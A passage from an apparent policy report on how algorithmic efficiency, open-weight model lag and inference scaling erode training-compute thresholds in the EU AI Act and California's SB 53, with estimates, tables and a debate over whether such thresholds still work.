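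The MIT brief suggests that governments regulate the large companies while only they have the most powerful models, and that the companies use this time to work out safety procedures. It adds that once such models are widespread, restricting hardware may no longer be enough, and governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. That would be much harder because all three are easy to copy.

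### Why cheaper training has not reduced spending

An essay from Epoch AI argued that more efficient training would increase demand for chips, not reduce it as many commentators expected when DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in early 2025. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute yields a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, and if those services can replace other things firms pay for, above all labour, firms will shift more spending to AI.

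Both effects fit the record of the deep-learning era, when spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that companies put the money they save into training smarter models and usually spend more in total. Anthropic needs investors to believe this, but his claim is supported so far by hardware investment, which *From AGI to ASI* estimates is still growing about 2.5× a year.

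The rebound may not last. The Epoch AI essay points out that in modern energy markets, greater efficiency usually reduces total use, unlike in the Jevons paradox, where using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Spending on ordinary computers has followed both patterns. It rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy once most buyers had what they needed. Demand for AI could level off in the same way if models stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot. If they can replace workers across the economy, demand could grow much further, since wages make up about 60% of US GDP and all computing hardware only about 0.6%.

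As long as the leaders reinvest their savings, R grows and smaller developers need longer to match the newest models. This strengthens the case for supervising the largest developers, who will keep reaching new capabilities first. The leaders' reinvestment does not slow smaller developers in reaching older capabilities.

### How much compute research needs

The calculation so far treats g as given. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a government that restricts compute might slow algorithmic progress too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by cataloguing 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 models or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in its experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

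Many of the 36 algorithmic improvements took very little compute to develop. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the improvements used a negligible number of operations. Some of these nine carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a full model, though they might still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

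Barnett found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would limiting them to eight H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone own twice the second limit without monitoring. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

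The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Researchers under a cap would economise or run their chips for longer, so more than half of the improvements might have survived. But published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed an idea still helped in a large model, so the share could also be lower. The compute used in these experiments grew by about 2.5× a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028, excluding those that use almost no compute, will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow research.

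Counting innovations also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, instead estimate how much compute each advance saves for the same performance. They call an advance compute-dependent if its benefit depends on scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50× for the transformer and 7 to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They classify both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances saved less. Rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range, reduced it by about the same.

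Sanderson and colleagues tested the distinction by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent methods made training much less efficient for the smaller model (0.5× and 0.7×) and slightly less efficient for the larger one (0.96× and 0.93×). Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5× in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger. That fall fits the theory poorly, since compute-independent gains should be similar at both sizes. Two models so close in size are also weak evidence about frontier training.

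Josephson, a co-author of the paper, attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to compute-dependent advances. Using the paper's own estimates and a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the share is closer to 85 or 90%. Josephson therefore expects chip controls to slow progress by making major breakthroughs harder to find and test, while smaller improvements continue. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer developers now train at the largest scales. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers can get.

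The two studies seem to disagree about chip controls, probably because they mostly measure different things. The transformer, for example, is the largest compute-dependent advance on Sanderson and colleagues' list, yet its inventors needed only eight chips, and the estimated gain of 20 to 50× comes from their original experiments. A rival with few chips can discover such a method, or read about it, but cannot run it at the scale where it is worth most. Chip controls therefore probably do more to limit the use of new algorithms than their discovery, at least until typical experiments become as large as Barnett projects.

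### How quickly capabilities reach open-weight models

Open-weight models provide the most direct evidence of how long closed developers keep a capability to themselves. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

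The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

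These figures imply a critical period of roughly half a year for a new capability, after which anyone with enough hardware can run a model that has it. The hardware is not always expensive. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. As an example of the consequences, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

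The lag is much weaker evidence that training now takes little compute, although some individual cases are striking. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much. Even if the compute required fell 60-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction would take seven months, longer than the gap between the two models. Distillation may explain some of the difference, as may error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

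The lag also depends on what a handful of companies publish. Once a model is published, anyone can use its capabilities, including people who could never have trained it. If those companies stopped publishing their best models, the lag would grow quickly, even if training stayed as cheap.

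## How inference compute substitutes for training compute

Anyone who runs a model can make it more capable without further training by giving it more compute for each task. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute. More inference can therefore make up for some training, though how much depends on the task and on how the user applies the extra compute.

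### Longer reasoning, more attempts and longer runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, which uses about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ for one pass, so its training used as much compute as about a trillion passes. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the number of FLOP in a pass is roughly the square root of the number used in training, though individual models vary a lot.

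A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass because the network has a fixed number of layers. By writing out intermediate steps, a reasoning model spreads a hard problem over thousands of passes and can change its approach when it detects a mistake. The gains are much larger if developers have used reinforcement learning to train the model to use the extra length well.

The user can also run the model on the same problem many times. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success after k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. The user then has to find a correct answer among the wrong ones. A computer can do this with little compute if the answer is a formal proof or a program with automatic tests. For an essay or a medical diagnosis, the user has to rely on a vote among the answers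 or on another model's judgement, and either can pick a wrong one.

The non-profit ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, solved 75.7% of the puzzles with 6 attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, because attempts can run in parallel.

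An agent is a model that works in steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Agents that work for hours use far more inference compute than a model giving a single answer, but much of the difference may simply reflect the size of the job. Only extra compute used on a task of the same size can substitute for training compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two reasons for higher inference use, and suggests that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable increases in the compute used on tasks of the same size.

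Performance on long runs also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a test on ARC Prize's newer benchmark, in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official software. With the same training, it scored 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense its history as the run grew longer. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI ran the test on its own model, using the public games.

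### Which tasks benefit, and why gains level off

Ord expects extra inference compute to help most when a solution can be checked objectively, and also on tasks that need methodical reasoning or take people a long time. A user can spend a thousand times more on a hard proof than on an easy question, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected smaller gains on tasks that need particular facts or a narrow skill such as rhyming. Thinking for longer can't supply a fact missing from a model's training, although an agent may be able to look it up.

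Repeated attempts stop helping if the model never finds the right approach, or if it can't reliably select the best attempt, since each new one may add another convincing wrong answer. Villalobos and Atkinson found this pattern in data from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. Its success rate kept rising with more attempts when any correct program counted, but levelled off when it could submit only ten. On mathematics problems, the success rate of Google's Minerva model levelled off even when any correct attempt counted.

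Longer reasoning has limits too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically flattens as its thinking time grows. Sometimes this is because few puzzles are left to solve. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both "High" and "Max" effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, "Max" raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

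Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at whether scores on several benchmarks plateau as models use more inference tokens. Among models released in each half-year, the best scores flattened above a certain number of tokens. On most of the benchmarks that number has grown over time, so newer models can use more inference before their scores plateau. The analysis is his own, but he did it on a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on training ceilings.

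He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests, the smaller one gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference substitutes less well for training on harder tasks, though the evidence is limited to two models from one developer.

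Which dangerous abilities inference can add also depends on how easy it is to check attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking and chip design among the few important tasks where checking may be easy. A hacker with a copy of the target software can see immediately whether an attack works, but someone trying to design a pathogen would need laboratory work to test each attempt.

### How much training compute inference can replace

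Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other. They concluded that models of the time could save training compute at roughly these rates while performing equally well:

| Kind of task | Extra inference per task | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100× | about 10× |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier sub-tasks | 100 to 1,000× | about 100× |
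| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000× | 1,000 to 10,000× |

These figures are from July 2023, over a year before the first reasoning models. The last row is the least certain. It comes from a curve that Villalobos and Atkinson extended over twice the range of their data, and they had low confidence in it.

Ord summarises this work as an exchange rate in which ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, often up to a plateau after a few tenfold increases. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. At his exchange rate, those four tenfold increases in inference are worth between 3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000 times more training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of his argument,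 uses a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, which fits his figure of 10²⁷.

Ruiloba Portilla's data give a newer estimate. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of models needed about 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while a group with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. He describes this difference in inference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (about 25×), but his token counts differ by a factor of only 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude). On a test of reasoning over long documents, the factor was about ten for a different pair of groups.

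| Exchange rate | Value of 10,000× inference in training compute | Model that a 10²⁴ FLOP model would match |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ord's range | 81× | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ord's rule of thumb | about 630× | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | about 720× | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rate implied by his token counts | about 2,800× | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| High end of Ord's range | 10,000× | 10²⁸ FLOP |

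The newer rates appear to support Ord's 10²⁷, but Ruiloba Portilla compared groups of different models, so better algorithms or data may explain some of the gap. He also counted tokens, and each token takes fewer operations in a smaller model, so the compute needed is lower than his figures suggest.

A bigger problem is that every row relies on the gains continuing through all four tenfold increases. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that they would usually stop sooner. The 10²⁴ model would match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on most language tasks and with 10²⁶ on tasks that take several steps of reasoning. It could match a 10²⁷ model only where answers are easy to check, and then it would need at least 100,000 times more inference, not 10,000. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise limits the trade to "often a few orders of magnitude".

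Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects developers to push them back. As evidence he cites o3, which used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini on ARC Prize's puzzles. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show one model improving over the whole range. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. There is good evidence that extra inference can match the gain from 10 or 100 times more training on suitable tasks, but not that it can match a thousandfold increase on all tasks, though reasoning models may have raised the limits estimated in 2023. Over 2025, Ord went from saying that inference scaling was "breaking" the strategy of training-compute thresholds to saying that it complicates the strategy, partly because the models with the most training can use extra inference too.

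Even if Ord's example held in full, replacing training with inference would save compute only for somebody who needed relatively few answers. By the square-root rule, one pass takes about 10¹² FLOP in a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 3 × 10¹³ in one trained with 10²⁷. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP from the larger model and 10¹⁵ from the smaller one. With 10,000 times more inference, the smaller model needs 10¹⁹ FLOP per answer, which would occupy an A100 chip at full speed for about nine hours. Because the smaller model saves almost 10²⁷ FLOP in training, it uses less compute in total for up to about 100 million answers. A popular AI service would soon exceed that number, but somebody who wanted help with a single attack would need far fewer.

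Companies that serve millions of people have a reason to make the opposite trade. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut the compute needed for each pass at least tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training, for instance by training a smaller model on more data. Developers have been moving in this direction. According to Ruiloba Portilla's figures, models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Many widely used models have therefore been trained with more compute than their abilities required.

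### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Extra inference compute at deployment improves only one answer and has to be repeated for the next. Ord draws several consequences from this. If a new model needs 100 times more inference for each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so its immediate effect on the world is smaller. The first systems able to do a person's job might cost more than the person. Users with more money get better answers, as when OpenAI charged ten times more for access to its most inference-heavy models. Inference is also easier than training to spread over several data centres, which matters for chip controls.

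Stolen or published weights lose some of their value too, because whoever has them must still pay for inference. Ord thinks this makes open-weight models somewhat less important, for good and ill. He makes an exception for people who care about only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. They can afford a lot of inference on each task, so more of the available models become good enough for their purpose.

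When a developer uses inference during training, it does the computation once and the improvement stays in the model's weights. The simplest way is to make synthetic data. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, a computer checks them, and the developer trains a new model on the best. If the developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP for this and the new model gives ten billion answers, that works out to 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, the same as one ordinary answer from the smaller model in the calculation above.

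A developer can also repeat the process, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go. It began with an untrained network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so played much better than the network alone (amplification). After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who won each game (distillation). The improved network then made the next round of search stronger.

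After training for 40 days on 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, its network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. More than 2,000 rating points therefore depended on computation during play.

Ord thinks the same cycle might work for language models and could speed up AI progress considerably. It could also stall early or need an ever larger model at each step, and as of October 2025 no lab was known to have made it work. Progress would be easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the cycle are in place, since models have become cheaper to run, but he cannot tell from his data whether any company is using it. If a company were, outsiders might not know how capable its unreleased models had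 become.

Reinforcement learning, which developers already use on a large scale, also consists largely of inference during training, because the model has to attempt each task many times. According to the report that Ord cites, xAI used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP on this for Grok 4, ten times the EU's threshold for a whole model. Ord writes that this does not seem to have improved Grok 4's performance much, and tentatively blames the "extreme inefficiency" of reinforcement learning. A plausible reason for the inefficiency is that a model learns from every token of text in pre-training, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single score. But nobody outside xAI can check how much reinforcement learning helped by comparing Grok 4 with a version that had less of it.

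Ord's main evidence is OpenAI's launch chart for o1. On that chart, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The percentages above give a factor of about 4,000. He concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers have to keep paying for inference to benefit from the training.

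Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, this is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Epoch AI doubts Ord's figure of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart and published only a few data points. Better methods can also increase the gain from extra compute. In one set of smaller experiments, one reinforcement-learning method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as another. Ord's figure therefore roughly describes OpenAI's methods in 2024, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget and there was less need to make it efficient.

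### What inference costs

ARC Prize estimates that the o3 preview in December 2024 cost $26 per puzzle with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024 attempts. It based both figures on the later price of o3-pro, because the o3 that OpenAI released was a different version from the preview. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5.

By 2026, models from cheaper product lines were beating the preview's best score of 87.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November list Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89.0% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July and cost only slightly more than earlier leading models. Prices for lower scores had fallen much sooner. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of the puzzles for about five cents each, while the older o1-pro needed about $11 for a comparable result.

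Studies of other benchmarks estimate how fast such costs fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on each benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5× a year on GPQA-Diamond and 12× on AIME-style mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was also about 5×, but it rests on so few models that the data are also compatible with no fall. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 5 to 10× a year. In one of its examples, reaching 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems cost about a third as much in December 2025 as eight months earlier.

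Ruiloba Portilla found a much faster fall, a median of 73× a year on an index that combines several benchmarks. His result is unstable, because a weighted average of the same trends gave 32,000× a year, but only 27× after he removed one outlying group. After two years, the preview's $4,560 a puzzle would have fallen to about $45 to $180 at 5 to 10× a year, and to less than a dollar at 73×.

Better algorithms explain only part of these falls. To isolate their effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which are hard to overprice because many companies can host them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. Costs fell faster for higher scores, by 31× a year in the top group on GPQA-Diamond and only 1.7× in the bottom group. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some of the fall also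 comes from developers using more training compute, through distillation and longer training of small models.

The best available score is getting more expensive to reach, even though the cost of reaching a fixed score is falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on their benchmarks rose 3 to 18× a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a better score takes 100 times as much inference, the total cost still rises tenfold. They also attribute about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond to higher spending on inference, but much less on the other two benchmarks. These estimates rest on few models. Only seven models set a new record on GPQA-Diamond during the period, and among them, adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate of progress.

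Demand could also push prices up for a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage that would make the best models more expensive to use, particularly for agents that handle long documents and histories, while ordinary users would move to smaller models. But supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a 4.6-fold increase over a year in the capacity to run agents, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

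Costs may fall more slowly in future, because very small models may never become good agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. If costs kept falling by 5 to 10× a year, a result that now costs 100 times as much as an ordinary answer would fall to today's cost of an ordinary answer in two to three years, and one that costs 10,000 times as much would do so in four to six years.

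## How training-compute thresholds lose accuracy, and how they can be repaired

A compute threshold is fixed in a legal text, but the models that developers can build with that much compute change every year. As spending grows, more companies train above the threshold, including many whose models are well behind the best. As training becomes more efficient, other companies can build very capable models below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the less capable models but miss more of the very capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

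### The thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act classifies models as posing "systemic risk" mainly if they have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before a model exists, so *Article 51* presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies this rule. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider must estimate the model's training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure to two significant digits.

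In the same notification, the provider can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It carries the burden of proof and has to comply while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The Commission has since told stakeholders that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Members of the panel also advise on classification, and the Commission includes compute measurement among their areas of expertise.

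Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that changes details of a statute without reopening all of it.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53 have both used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 doesn't let any regulator designate a model below its threshold as covered, so only the legislature can correct the threshold if it becomes outdated.

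| Rule | Training compute | What it triggers | How the figure can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Delegated act |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Indication that the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply | New guidelines |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Definition of a "frontier model" | New statute |
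| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Reports to the US government | Rescinded in January 2025 |

The EU's figure of 10²³ FLOP shows how loosely training compute tracks even simple properties of a model, such as its size. The Commission chose the figure as typical of models with about a billion parameters, and published compute estimates for eight such models. The estimates varied almost ninefold, from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the smallest models, with 600 million parameters, took more compute than one with 3.8 billion because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

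### Which computation counts

Unless the law specifies which operations count, a developer can move a model across a threshold by choosing which ones to report. The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what should and shouldn't be counted.

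| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
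| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs in reinforcement learning |

If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the EU total. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning presumably count for the same reason. The EU total therefore includes much of the inference a developer uses during training, but not inference at deployment. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

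The treatment of distillation can produce odd results. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation for large models of the standard design is six operations per parameter per token, so training takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a private teacher model with a trillion parameters generated all the tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that took another 10²⁵ FLOP. The total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold.

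If the teacher's text was already public, or the teacher wrote only a twentieth of the student's training text, the student would stay well below the threshold. In every case the total leaves out the teacher's own training, which may have taken a hundred times more compute than the student's. A capable distilled model can therefore be under the threshold even when its developer reports everything correctly.

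The rules on modification leave a second gap. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds 10²⁵, but the company added just under a third of the original compute, so it would ordinarily not become the provider.

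The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion forward-looking. It may become relevant sooner than the Commission implies. If xAI used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, another company that did the same to an open-weight model would easily pass the threshold.

Providers' estimates may be wrong by up to 30%, so a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be slightly over 10²⁵. This error matters less than algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, less than three months of progress makes as much difference as a 30% error.

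### More models above the threshold

The EU's figure dates from 2023. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to exceed it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article for the regulatory news service MLex.

This happens quickly because, at the rates given in *From AGI to ASI*, growing budgets and cheaper chips together raise the compute available for training about 3.75× a year. A developer that now trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps pace with this growth passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 21 months. A developer that never raises its budget still passes it in under six years, because chips become cheaper.

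Many of these models are false positives under the Act's own definition. The European Commission states that the level of capabilities that counts as "high-impact" is not fixed and should rise as the best models improve. A company with a model two years behind the frontier can rebut the presumption, but it has to prepare a case, and Commission staff have to assess it. If every such company did this, the staff would spend much of their time on models that need little attention.

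A model that can help a novice make a pathogen could also escape the duties this way once it is no longer among the most advanced, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

### Capable models below the threshold

A capability that first took C operations falls below a threshold of T operations after t years, where g is the efficiency rate and

t = ln(C/T) / ln g

| Compute when first reached | Threshold | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
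|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ (EU) | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ (EU) | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ (SB 53) | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

These are the times until somebody could train such a model below the threshold, and the actual training may come later. A follower that can distil a stronger model is probably closer to the middle column than the left one. Extra inference compute shortens the wait on suitable tasks, where it can make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. A user could then get the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from a 10²⁵ FLOP model without waiting for any improvement in training.

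More training compute doesn't always mean a more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for the less capable GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had apparently gained more from post-training a smaller model than it would have from another very large pre-training run. A regulator who judged the two models only by training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

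Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again. But if its estimate of about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 is right, the leading model of one of the best-known AI companies was trained with more than six times the EU threshold and still fell below the threshold in California's SB 53.

### The debate over thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly. Small models often outperform older and larger ones, and better data or extra inference can improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Researchers also cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so lawmakers have little basis for choosing one threshold over another. She concluded that the thresholds then in law were likely to fail.

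Heim and Koessler defend a threshold only as a first filter, so much of this criticism doesn't weaken their case. Hooker's objections are strongest against a rule that treats compute as a measure of danger. A filter only needs to be better than the other information the regulator has before training starts, which is usually very little.

How badly a threshold fails also depends on which models it misses. Suppose the first five models with some dangerous ability all come from leading companies and are all above the threshold. Two years later, the same companies train five more such models above it, and fifteen followers each train one below it. The threshold covers only 25% of these newer models, compared with 100% of the first group. It still gave the regulator the earliest possible warning that the ability existed, but it no longer identifies everyone who has it.

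This fits Ord's later view that inference scaling only complicates thresholds. If he is right, the most capable models will continue to use a great deal of training compute, and a threshold will still cover them. That would be of some help to a regulator who wants to know what those models can do, but much less to one who wants to know how many groups could build a particular weapon.

Caparelli Piochi thinks the damage is greater. In *The Inference Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, he argues that developers can combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference to match frontier models without facing the stricter rules. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1.

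The example shows that a capable model can stay below the EU threshold, but it is poor evidence that inference was the reason. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, so heavy inference can't easily explain how DeepSeek caught up with it. More efficient training, distillation or o1 having used only modest training compute could explain it. Caparelli Piochi also cites better evidence, a finding that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings. If both models learned from the same amount of data, the larger one took about fourteen times as much compute to train. That gap is enough to put one model just above 10²⁶ and the other below 10²⁵.

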